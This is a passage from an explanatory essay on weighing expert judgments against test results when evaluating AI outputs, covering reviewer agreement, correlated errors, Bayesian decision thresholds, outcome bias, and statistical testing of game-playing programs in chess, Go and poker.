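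Averaging the three ratings raised the overall ICC from 0.269 to 0.525, because it divides the variance from disagreement by three. That helps if reviewers are making random errors around a shared standard, but these psychiatrists had different standards. One gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 for how clearly they set out the AI system's limits. In interviews, this psychiatrist explained that a high mark required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. An average of their marks corresponds to neither standard, and adding more psychiatrists with the same range of views would only make that average more stable.

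In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts scored 21 AI-written plans for a lung cancer study on a seven-point scale, and the ICC for a single rating of overall quality was −0.15. The ICC estimates a share of variance, and the estimate can be negative even though the true share can't. This can happen when the plans are similar in quality and the sample is small, because the calculation takes the spread between the plans' average scores and subtracts the part that disagreement alone would produce. Suppose one expert scores four plans 5, 6, 5 and 6, and the other scores them 6, 5, 6 and 5. The experts are only a point apart on each plan, but every plan averages 5.5, so the scores can't separate good plans from bad ones.

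In the actual study, the experts differed by 0.67 points on average. The researchers tested whether a package of medical research instructions improved the plans. Plans made with it scored 0.39 points higher, which is very weak evidence of an improvement given how much the experts disagreed and how few plans there were. All the researchers work for the company behind the package, and they say the result confirms nothing.

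Experts can agree much better than this. In Goldfarb and colleagues' work on AI news answers, two experts applying written standards scored 0.83 and 0.69 for agreement on source quality, on a scale where 0 is chance. Judging a news source may be easier than judging a reply to a suicidal person, so it isn't clear how much the standards improved agreement.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the experts are right, since people with the same training can make the same mistake. But frequent disagreement does show that they are unreliable. If two reviewers give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 40% of outputs, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates average at least 20%.

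The same problem affects tests that use a majority of experts as the answer key. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labeled, and scored three other radiologists against the majority. The three matched the majority about 95% of the time when all five had agreed, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two, which is not much better than chance. A poor score on such cases may reflect a disputed answer key rather than a lack of skill, and AI systems can look as good as experts there because nobody scores well. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately by level of agreement, but an answer key that doesn't depend on opinion is a better remedy where one is possible.

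### Testing reviewers on known items

The most direct way to measure reviewers' reliability is to mix outputs of known status into their ordinary work. In METR's study, for example, maintainers reviewed some already accepted changes alongside the AI-written ones.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five data sets that could be used for such a test. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. Each contains correct and flawed answers, and experts have marked or described many of the errors. Some errors are natural mistakes by AI models, while others were introduced deliberately. For the science questions, specialists revised most of the wrong solutions, aiming for errors subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access. For the programming problems, an AI model inserted a bug and the researchers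 ran tests to confirm that it made the program fail.

On the medical questions, a single clinician rejected only 8% of the correct answers but accepted 56% of the flawed ones. Approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of 92 to 56, or about 1.7, which is only weak evidence that an answer is correct. Rejection has a ratio of 8 to 44, or about 0.18, which is evidence of more than five to one that the answer is flawed. On the programming problems, reviewers accepted 99% of correct solutions and about 2% of flawed ones, so approval there has a ratio of about 45.

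The medical figures come from unusually hard questions, 80% of which the AI model had answered wrongly. The answer key comes from an exam, so it is also a form of expert judgment. Recchia and colleagues dropped 97 of the 319 questions because neither of two clinicians had chosen the exam's answer. An organization can copy the method, but it shouldn't assume that the same rates apply to its own experts.

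The first step is to collect outputs whose correctness was settled by something other than the reviewers' opinion, such as a checked proof, a completed trial or a resolved forecast. The collection should include correct but unconventional outputs, because a reviewer who is excellent on routine work may reject nearly everything unfamiliar. Good candidates are outputs that specialists doubted at first but that later passed a sound test. The reviewers must not already know the result, which rules out famous cases like AlphaGo's 37th move. The collection should also include unconventional outputs that turned out to be wrong, since otherwise a reviewer could score well by approving anything strange.

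Someone other than the reviewers should then sort the items into conventional and unconventional, remove any clues to their origin and mix them in with the new outputs. The reviewers shouldn't know how many of the items are wrong. Partway through their project, Recchia and colleagues told their clinicians that the AI model did badly on these questions. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model then fell from 69% to 58%. The other clinicians' rate did not change.

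Suppose a reviewer judges 200 seeded items, with these results:

| Seeded items | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones rejected | Likelihood ratio of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5 of 50 (10%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 0.13 |
| Unconventional | 30 of 50 (60%) | 45 of 50 (90%) | 0.67 |
| All together | 35 of 100 (35%) | 85 of 100 (85%) | 0.41 |

This reviewer is eight times as likely to reject a bad output as a good one when the output is conventional, but only 1.5 times as likely when it is unconventional. Using the combined figure would give the reviewer's objections too much weight when an AI system has proposed something new. The estimates are also rough. With 50 items, an observed false rejection rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 46% to 74%.

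### How many opinions ten experts provide

Ten experts who all object to an output seem to provide ten pieces of evidence. They provide much less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two experts. The average of n experts is then about as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula for the effective number of experts comes from comparing variances. If each expert's error has variance v, the average of n independent errors has variance v/n. If the errors have correlation r, the variance of the average rises to v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent experts whose average would have that same variance. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective number of 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8. A hundred such experts would count as 1.98, and no number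 of them could count as more than 2. Reducing the correlation helps far more than adding experts. Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.2 count as about 3.6.

Seeded items also provide an estimate of r. Suppose two reviewers each misjudge 20% of the items. If their errors were independent, they would both misjudge the same item 4% of the time. If they do so 12% of the time, the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.5. A separate estimate for unconventional items is useful because experts who learned from the same textbooks and cases will probably find the same things strange, so their errors may be most alike there.

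Ignoring the correlation can lead to overconfidence. Suppose a single approval has a likelihood ratio of 4. Ten independent approvals would have a combined ratio of 4^10, or about a million. If correlation reduces the effective number of approvals to 1.8, the combined ratio is about 12. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula applies to averages of scores and not strictly to votes, but it is much more accurate than a million.

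An organization can lower the correlation between reviewers' errors by choosing people with different training and collecting their verdicts before they talk to each other. A second statistician who would make the same assumption about the data as the first adds little, and a nurse who has watched patients take the drug may add much more.

### What a stated reason adds

Once someone has checked an objection such as "the dose in step 4 is ten times the safe limit", the reviewer's track record no longer matters. But an objection such as "this plan feels dangerous" contains no specific claim to check, so how far to trust it depends entirely on the reviewer's track record.

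Asking reviewers for their reasons also shows when they reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In the medical part of FindTheFlaws, the clinician identified the actual error in only 34% of the flawed answers. A reviewer who rejects a bad answer for a mistaken reason was right by luck and may miss the next bad answer.

But a reason is useful only if someone checks it. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screen 48 proposals for a global health competition. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal, sometimes with a written rationale. Screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria when it came with a rationale, but the rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. The experts were as susceptible to the rationales as the other volunteers. These rationales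 came from an AI system, but a fluent objection from a human expert could well have the same effect on a committee that doesn't investigate it.

An unexplained impression can still be valuable, as the neonatal nurses' impressions were. Researchers confirmed the nurses' cues with nurses at a different hospital and turned them into a training program. Similarly, when a reviewer with a good record objects to an AI output but can't say why, the best response is to go through specific features of the output with them, identify which ones prompt the objection, and test whether those features predict failure.

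## Deciding when the outcome should overrule the experts

Once an organization knows how often its experts and its tests make mistakes, it can use Bayes' rule to combine expert judgments with test results. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that an output is right with the chance that it is wrong. A probability of 10%, for example, is odds of 1 to 9.

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the expert verdict × likelihood ratio of the test result

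*Likelihood ratios*, a guide to clinical practice, explains that doctors combine the results of several diagnostic tests in the same way. The prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone has examined the output, should come from the record of similar outputs. Setting them from the experts' first impression and then multiplying by the likelihood ratio for the experts' rejection counts the same opinion twice.

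### A worked example

Suppose one in ten of an AI system's unconventional outputs is right. Experts reject 90% of the wrong ones and 40% of the right ones, so a rejection has a likelihood ratio of 40 to 90, or 0.44. A test passes 95% of right outputs and 5% of wrong ones, so a pass has a ratio of 19. If the experts reject an output and it then passes the test, the odds that it is right are 1/9 × 0.44 × 19, or about 0.94, a probability of about 48%.

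The same calculation for 10,000 outputs shows where the answer comes from:

| Stage | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Experts reject | 400 | 8,100 | 5% |
| Then pass one test | 380 | 405 | 48% |
| Then pass a second, independent test | 361 | 20 | 95% |

The first pass raises the probability about tenfold, but the output is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Wrong outputs were so common to begin with that even a 5% error rate lets through more of them than there are right ones. Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

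| Change to the example | After rejection and one pass | After a second independent pass |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 48% | 95% |
| One output in 100 is right | 8% | 62% |
| Half of outputs are right | 89% | 99% |
| Experts reject only 5% of right outputs | 10% | 69% |
| Test passes 1% of wrong outputs | 82% | 99.8% |
| Test passes 20% of wrong outputs | 19% | 53% |
| Test passes only 80% of right outputs | 44% | 93% |

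How much a pass should count depends heavily on the share of wrong outputs that the test passes, and very little on the share of right outputs that it fails. If the experts almost never reject a right output, their rejection should usually outweigh a single pass.

A failed test can also overrule the experts' approval. In the original example, approval has a ratio of 60 to 10 and raises the probability from 10% to 40%. A failed test then lowers it to about 3%.

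### When two tests share a flaw

Multiplying by 19 a second time is valid only if a wrong output that passed the first test still has just a 5% chance of passing the next. Suppose instead that both tests use the same faulty data, and that 4% of wrong outputs pass both because of it. The first test passes 405 of the 8,100 wrong outputs that the experts rejected, 324 of them because of the faulty data. Those 324 also pass the second test, along with about one more by luck. That leaves 361 right outputs and 325 wrong ones, so the probability that an output is right after two passes is 53% instead of 95%. The second pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

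The overlap can be large in practice. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 1,309 patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time, and 63 of those tested positive again. If the results had been independent, only about 11 would have done so. A first positive result multiplied the odds of cancer by about 9, but a second multiplied them by only about 1.8. Both figures are rough because only ten of the patients had cancer.

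A shared flaw also produced a famous false result in physics. In September 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos, nearly massless particles, had traveled the 730 km from the CERN laboratory slightly faster than light. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* describes the checks that followed. In November, the team repeated the measurement with shorter pulses of particles, which ruled out one source of error, but the neutrinos still seemed too fast. Both measurements used a timing system with a faulty fiber-optic component. A neighboring experiment, ICARUS, had its own timing and detected only seven neutrinos from the beam, all consistent with the speed of light. The OPERA team later corrected its paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), which now reports no detectable difference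 from the speed of light.

OPERA had recorded more than 15,000 neutrino events, but a larger sample reduces only random error. Suppose 1% of careful experiments contain a hidden fault that would make neutrinos appear to travel faster than light. The likelihood ratio of the result then cannot exceed 100, however many neutrinos the team counts. If the prior odds of faster-than-light neutrinos were one in a million, the final odds would be at most one in 10,000. Physicists had good reason to start with very low odds, since many earlier tests had found no violation of relativity.

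Asking a second AI system to check an output has the same weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At those rates, when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

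Choosing a model from another company may not help much, though the evidence is mixed. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as among Google's own models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer. Both studies found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Weaker models shared few errors with the leading ones but made many more mistakes of their own.

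As with reviewers, evaluators can measure how often two tests miss the same errors by running both on outputs already known to be right or wrong. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes this use of repeated tests. Evaluators should find what fraction of the wrong outputs that pass the first test also pass the second, and use that fraction to calculate the second test's likelihood ratio.

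### What each error costs

Whether to accept an output also depends on the cost of each possible error. Let p be the probability that the output is right, C the loss from a false acceptance and B the loss from a false rejection. Accepting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C, and rejecting has an expected loss of p × B. Accepting is therefore better when

p > C ÷ (C + B)

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published an equivalent rule in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In the medical version, C is the net harm of treating someone without the disease and B is the net benefit of treating someone who has it (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018, *The threshold model revisited*).

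Suppose the output in the worked example is a new combination of drugs, with a 48% probability of being effective. A journal is considering whether to publish it as an idea for others to test. Publishing a wrong idea would waste some researchers' time, while losing a right one might be four times as bad. The journal's threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%, so it should publish. A hospital might consider giving patients a bad treatment nine times as harmful as withholding a good one. Its threshold is 90%, so it should not adopt the treatment on the same evidence. A second independent pass would raise the probability to 95%, which is enough for the hospital, but two passes with the shared flaw would leave it at only 53%.

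These weights are value judgments, and the people affected may disagree about them. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term to the rule to represent how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment. A patient who weighed them three times as heavily as the hospital does would have a threshold of about 96% and could reasonably refuse the treatment even after two independent passes.

Often the decision maker can also run another test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two further thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for deciding whether to do so. Below the lower threshold, the decision maker should reject without testing, because even a pass would leave the probability too low for acceptance. Above the upper one, they should accept without testing, because even a failure would leave it high enough. For the hospital and the test in this example,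 the two thresholds are about 32% and 99.4% if the test costs nothing. Expense and delay narrow the range in which testing is worthwhile.

At 48%, then, the hospital has reason to run an independent test. Repeating a test with the shared flaw would be pointless, because a pass would raise the probability only to 53% and the hospital would still reject the treatment. Even at 95%, a cheap third test would be worth running before treating patients.

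### Outcome bias

Many recommendations are gambles, and a good gamble can turn out badly. People still tend to judge a decision by its outcome, even when they know everything the decision maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician's decision and information were the same. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by an average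 of 0.70. Of the eight students asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven still gave higher ratings after successes.

The original sample was small, and each student saw both versions of a case. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Most of these participants thought the outcome should count, but the bias also appeared among the few who thought it shouldn't.

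Outcome bias can even lead people to prefer the worse decision maker. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a fictional student drew a card from a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck that was half red. Red cards won money. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck had few red ones, but not after a red card. Yet 13 of 29 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them when the student had switched after a red card and won both draws, compared with 3 of 29 when the student had switched after a black card and lost both.

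The likelihood ratio shows how little one success can prove. Suppose an AI system recommends an operation and puts the risk of death at 8%, surgeons put it at 30%, and the patient survives. Survival had a probability of 92% if the AI system was right and 70% if the surgeons were, so the ratio is only about 1.3 in the AI system's favor. A death would have given a ratio of about 0.27, which is stronger evidence, in the surgeons' favor, but far from conclusive. If 20 similar patients in a row survived, the combined ratio would be about 240, and the surgeons would have good reason to revise their estimate.

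### When it is right to judge by results

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be useful evidence about decisions in two situations. The first is when the person judging lacks information that the decision maker had. If a space shuttle explodes, an outsider who knows nothing else about the launch can reasonably suspect a bad decision. The second is when similar decisions recur, because each result helps to estimate the odds for the next one.

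The philosopher Brian Hedden defends learning from outcomes more broadly in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, which discusses the related tendency to think an event was more predictable once it has happened. He argues that evidence points toward the truth more often than away from it, so learning that something happened is a reason to think the earlier evidence supported it. This can hold even for someone who has all of that evidence but may have misread it. For example, an analyst may be unsure which of two formulas to use, when one gives a patient a 99.9% chance of developing cancer and the other gives 0.1%. If the patient develops cancer, the analyst should trust the first formula more. Wittlin makes a similar point about trials in *Hindsight Evidence*, where a bad outcome can be evidence of bad decision-making.

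Hedden calls his defense partial, because people can still adjust their views too much. Baron and Hershey's experiment with simple gambles suggests that they do. Participants knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the result and that the gambler had no extra information, so they could learn almost nothing from a win or a loss. On a scale from −30 to 30, they still rated the choice of an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 after a win and −6.5 after a loss.

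Both of Baron and Hershey's conditions often apply to AI systems. An outsider may not know what a system based its recommendation on, and the same system may make thousands of similar recommendations. A long record of results is therefore a sound basis for judging it.

### Conditions for overruling

A successful outcome should overrule the experts when all of these conditions hold:

- The test measures the claim itself, and someone has looked for faults in the test and ways to game it.
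- The evaluators have counted every attempt and have a good estimate of how often the test passes wrong outputs of this kind.
- The experts' objection is one they would also make to many right outputs, for example that the reasoning is unfamiliar or hard to follow.
- The probability that the output is right exceeds C ÷ (C + B), after allowing for the objection and for any flaws the tests share.

An expert objection should hold despite a pass if any of these is true:

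- The expert has named a fault that defeats the claim, someone else has confirmed it, and the test could not have detected it.
- The objection concerns a serious harm that the test did not measure, such as heart damage from a drug tested only for its effect on tumors.
- The objection rests on a large body of earlier outcomes, and the new result is too weak to outweigh them. The physicists' doubts about OPERA were of this kind.

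Most other disagreements call for another test, and the objection should guide its design. If surgeons suspect that an AI system underestimates the risk for elderly patients, the new test needs results from elderly patients. If experts doubt the equipment, the new test should use different equipment, as ICARUS did.

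## Using game results to validate a strategy

When an AI system wins at chess, Go or poker, people may conclude that it is stronger than its opponent, that its strategy is better than the alternatives, or that a particular move was good. A match tests strength directly, because strength in a game is the ability to win it. The result is weaker evidence about a strategy, since the winner also made many other choices, and weaker still about a single move.

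### Which player is stronger

Chess and Go players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 200-point lead corresponds to a score of about 76%, a 100-point lead to 64%, and a 10-point lead to 51.4%. Testers also use the formula in reverse to estimate the rating difference from a match score.

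A short match gives only a rough estimate of the Elo difference between two players. If the players are of similar strength and never draw, the standard error of the score after n games is 0.5 ÷ √n, or 5 percentage points after 100 games. A player who wins 55 of 100 games therefore has an estimated lead of 35 Elo points, but the 95% interval runs from 33 points weaker than the opponent to 106 points stronger.

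AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol by four games to one. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have won at least four games in 6 of the 32 equally likely sequences of results, or about 19% of the time. The score fits best with AlphaGo having an 80% chance of winning each game, but a 4–1 result is only 2.6 times as likely in that case as it is between equals. The match made headlines because a professional of Lee's rank had lost at all, but it was a weak measurement of strength. Many more games have since left no doubt that the best Go programs are stronger than any human in ordinary play.

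A shorter match in 2026 drew similar attention. Lantz reports in *go lives* that the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, by two games to one with a handicap worth about one extra move at the start. If the handicap made the two sides equal, this score would be about twice as likely as it would be if KataGo still won 70% of such games. Three games are too few to show which assumption is closer to the truth.

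Small differences in strength take far more games to detect than large ones. A 10-Elo lead raises the expected score per game by 1.44 percentage points. A test at the usual 5% threshold has 80% power when that increase is about 2.8 times the standard error, which requires about 9,500 games without draws. A 100-Elo lead requires only about 100. Draws reduce the number because a draw is closer to the average score than a win or a loss. If half the games are draws, detecting the 10-Elo lead takes about 4,700.

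### Stopping a match early

Stopping a test after 3,000 games instead of 9,500 saves time if the answer is already clear, but a tester who keeps checking the score and stops as soon as it looks significant will make too many mistakes. If two players are equally strong and the tester checks at five evenly spaced points, using the 5% threshold each time, one player will appear stronger about 14% of the time. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) describes the same problem in detecting chess cheats, where repeated checks on a player during a tournament produce more false alarms than the threshold suggests.

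The sequential probability ratio test avoids this problem. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for chess programmers, explains how to use it to test whether a new version of a program is better than the old one. The programmer chooses two hypotheses, for example that the new version is no stronger and that it is 10 Elo stronger. The two versions then play each other. After every game, the testing software multiplies a running likelihood ratio by the result's probability under the second hypothesis divided by its probability under the first. Without draws, a win for the new version multiplies the ratio by 0.514 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.029, and a loss multiplies it by about 0.971.

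The match ends when the ratio reaches 19 (95% to 5%) in favor of either hypothesis, which keeps the chance of each kind of error at about 5%. Programmers usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, so the bounds appear in their results as 2.94 and −2.94. Checking after every game is safe because, if the new version is no stronger, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 20 is at most one in 20, however long the match lasts. Turk and Polson base their test for cheating on this theorem, known as Ville's inequality.

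A match of fixed length would need about 13,000 games to distinguish 0 Elo from 10 Elo with 5% false positive and false negative rates. The sequential test needs about 6,400 on average if the true difference is exactly 0 or 10 Elo. It takes longest when the true difference is 5 Elo, where the average is about 10,500 games and some matches go on for much longer.

Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes how the developers of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, use a version of this test. They count games in pairs, with each version playing both sides of the same opening. Engine matches usually start from prepared opening positions, some of which favor White or Black, and pairing the games cancels out that advantage. If White always wins from a given opening, each version wins once and every pair ends 1–1, which shows no difference between the versions. The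 same games would look like a random series of wins and losses if they were counted separately. Each pair has five possible scores, from two losses to two wins, and the test uses the frequency of each.

The developers also set their bounds in "normalized Elo", which divides a player's lead by the standard deviation of the results. A 5-Elo lead is easier to detect when many games are drawn, so two tests with the same bounds in ordinary Elo could take very different amounts of computer time. With normalized bounds, the expected length of a test no longer depends on how often the engines draw or which openings they play.

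The programmers' guide reports one completed test, which compared the hypotheses that a new version was 0 Elo or 5 Elo stronger. The new version won 1,197 games, lost 1,030 and drew 1,959. After these 4,186 games, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio was 2.90, just over the upper bound of 2.89. The bounds were 2.89 and −2.25 because this programmer accepted a 10% chance of missing a real improvement. The estimated lead was 13.9 Elo, with a margin of error of 7.6, but the guide warns against relying on that estimate. The test is designed to choose between two hypotheses, and a test that stops when the results look good tends to exaggerate the size of an improvement.

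### Removing luck from poker results

In poker, luck matters so much that even very long matches can be inconclusive. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against a program called Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand). Yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance, according to *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). The paper introduces a method, also called AIVAT, for getting more information out of each hand.

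The method starts with a value function, a formula that estimates how many chips a player can expect to win from any situation in the game. The evaluator then corrects the result of each hand in three ways:

- For each card dealt, the evaluator calculates the average value over all the cards that could have come, subtracts the value after the card that did come, and adds the difference to the result. A lucky card therefore lowers the player's corrected result.
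- Good poker players also choose some of their actions at random, for example by bluffing a certain fraction of the time. If the evaluator knows the program's probabilities, the same correction removes the luck in those choices.
- The opponent cannot see the program's private cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were. The evaluator can therefore replace the actual result with an average over all the private cards the program might have held, weighted by how likely it was to have played each of them this way.

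As a simplified example of the correction for a card, suppose the last card helps the program one time in four. The value function estimates the program's expected winnings as 60 chips after a good card and −20 after a bad one, so the average before the card is 0.25 × 60 − 0.75 × 20, or zero. The correction is −60 after a good card and +20 after a bad one. If the program actually wins 70 chips after a good card and loses 25 after a bad one, its corrected results are 10 and −5. The average is −1.25 chips with or without the correction, but the corrected results are 15 chips apart instead of 95, so estimating the average takes far fewer hands.

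The value function is a judgment about the position, made without knowing how the hand ends, and may be poor. Suppose it got the card's effect backwards and valued the program's prospects at 10 chips after a good card and 30 after a bad one. The corrected results would then be 85 and −30, which are further apart than the original results, but their average would still be −1.25. The corrections always average zero because the evaluator knows the true probability of each card, which makes the estimate unbiased. A bad value function can therefore waste the evaluator's effort, but it cannot make a losing player look like a winner on average.

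In tests on no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of a hand's result from about 26 chips to about 8. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by a factor of about ten. Burch and colleagues achieved this with a crude value function. In a tiny form of poker where they could calculate the values almost perfectly, they removed more than 99% of the standard deviation. The reduction fell to between 48% and 75% when one of the players used a very different strategy from the one the value function was based on.

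AIVAT changed the apparent result of a famous 2019 experiment in which the poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands at tables with five human professionals. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that, by chip count, Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand (standard error 88). After the AIVAT corrections, it won 48 (standard error 25). The two results are compatible because the first was so imprecise that it could easily have come from a player who wins 48 on average. Reaching the same precision by counting chips would have taken about 124,000 hands.

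Kim and Sandholm also found a serious way to misuse the method. The corrections are guaranteed to average zero only if the evaluator chooses the value function without looking at the hands it will correct. They took the hands from the Pluribus experiment and adjusted the value function until the corrected results varied as little as possible. According to these results, all 14 players won more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals consider a win rate of 100 immense, and the players can't all have won, because every chip one player wins comes from another. The researchers then adjusted the function to support particular conclusions, producing for each player one analysis "proving" that the player was a winner and another "proving" that the player was a loser, both with overwhelming statistical significance.

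Nothing suggests that the original Pluribus analysis had this fault, and Sandholm was one of the program's creators. But anyone who receives a corrected result should ask for the raw result and for evidence that the evaluators fixed the value function before the match. If the two results differ by much more than their standard errors allow, the correction is faulty.

### Which strategy is better

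To test a strategy, researchers can keep the player the same and change only how it plays. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) did this with language models playing poker. They wrote a library of expert advice and software that selects the advice relevant to each decision and narrows the choice of actions. The models then played GTOWizard, a strong poker program whose benchmark uses AIVAT, a method for reducing the effect of luck on the results. GPT-5.5 lost 132 (±25) thousandths of a big blind per hand on its own and 57 (±21) with the library.

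The improvement is much larger than the margins, so this is good evidence that the package helps GPT-5.5 against GTOWizard. The results don't show whether any particular piece of advice is sound, because the researchers changed everything at once. They also don't establish how the models rank. With the library, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 80 with a margin of 29 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 87 with a margin of 64, so either could be as good as GPT-5.5.

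Comparing many similar strategies is harder. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had Stockfish play 17,400 chess games against itself. Each game had to begin with one of ten first moves for White, or with one of ten replies by Black to the most common first move, 1.e4. Stockfish played 290 games for each opening at each of three strength settings. Since the same engine played both sides, preparation and differences in skill could not affect the comparison.

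Statistical tests found no reliable evidence that the players' strength changed the relative merits of the openings. White's most successful first move was 1.e4 at the lowest strength setting, 1.d4 at the middle one and 1.Nf3 at the highest, but two of the leads in the study were by a single game.

An opening's win rate over 290 games has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. If the true win rates of the ten openings have a standard deviation of about 3 points, luck affects the ranking as much as quality does. Flick and colleagues simulated this situation 20,000 times, and the opening with the best record was truly the best in only about 44% of the simulations. Raising that share to 80% took about 5,000 games per opening. When all ten openings were equally good, the best and worst records typically differed by about 9 points.

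Shortlisting the strongest openings takes fewer games than identifying the single best one. In the same simulations, the truly best opening was among the top three 78% of the time, so a few hundred games can produce a useful shortlist. They can also reveal a large difference between openings. As a check on their methods, the researchers analyzed 2,030 games of Connect Four, in which the first player can force a win only by starting in the center column. The first player won 63.1% of the games that started there, 22.5 percentage points more than the average for the other columns.

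In chess, the result for the quiet first move 1.d3 looked more solid than the rankings. The move won 40.0% of its 870 games, while the other nine moves won 46.9%. The difference remained statistically significant after Flick and colleagues corrected for having picked out the weakest of ten moves. They then wrote down the hypothesis that 1.d3 was worse and tested it on new games. In the new test, 1.d3 won 37.4% of 270 games, against 40.0% for the other moves, and the difference was no longer significant.

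The new games neither confirmed the weakness nor ruled it out. The second test had about 70% power to detect a gap as large as the original one, so the chance of a null result was 30% if that gap was real and 95% if there was no gap. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.32, or roughly three to one against a gap of that size. If the true gap was only 3 points, the power was 24% and the ratio is 0.8, which is almost no evidence against it. A coach who believes from experience that 1.d3 is slightly inferior has no reason to change that view.

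Flick and colleagues also tested using such a ranking to choose moves. They had Stockfish try four replies to each of three White first moves, picked the replies with the best records, and compared them in new games with letting the engine choose freely. The picked replies scored 3 to 4 points lower, although the difference could have been due to chance. One would expect this if luck had contributed a good deal to their earlier records.

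The results also depend on how success is measured. White's win rate fell from 51.0% to 42.4% at higher strength settings, but this may overstate how much less effective White's openings became, because draws also became much more common. Assuming draws were equally frequent in both halves of the experiment, White's average score, counting draws as half a point, fell only from 53.4% to 51.8%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different computer and a rewritten program, the draw rate at the lowest setting rose from 1.1% to 18.8%, so an opening's win rate depends partly on the equipment.

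### Whether a single move was good

On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's. This is a common way to press an opponent's stone toward the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth line from the edge, farther out than players normally would. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) cites the AlphaGo team's estimate that a human would have had a one-in-10,000 chance of playing the move. A participant in the forum discussion *what was so great about move 37* recalls that the commentators first suspected someone had entered the wrong move, then said they didn't understand it, then said players knew such moves to be bad, and were finally pleasantly surprised.

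AlphaGo's win is very weak evidence that the move was brilliant, because a strong player usually wins despite an occasional poor move. Many accounts nevertheless treat the win as proof. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes David Silver, who led the research behind AlphaGo, as saying that the move made a beautiful pattern in the middle of the board that "ended up winning the game". He may be right, but the win adds little support. Suppose AlphaGo had an 80% chance of winning after a good move and a 75% chance after a mediocre one. The win then has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 75, or about 1.07. Even if a bad move would have reduced its chances to 60%, the ratio would be only 1.33.

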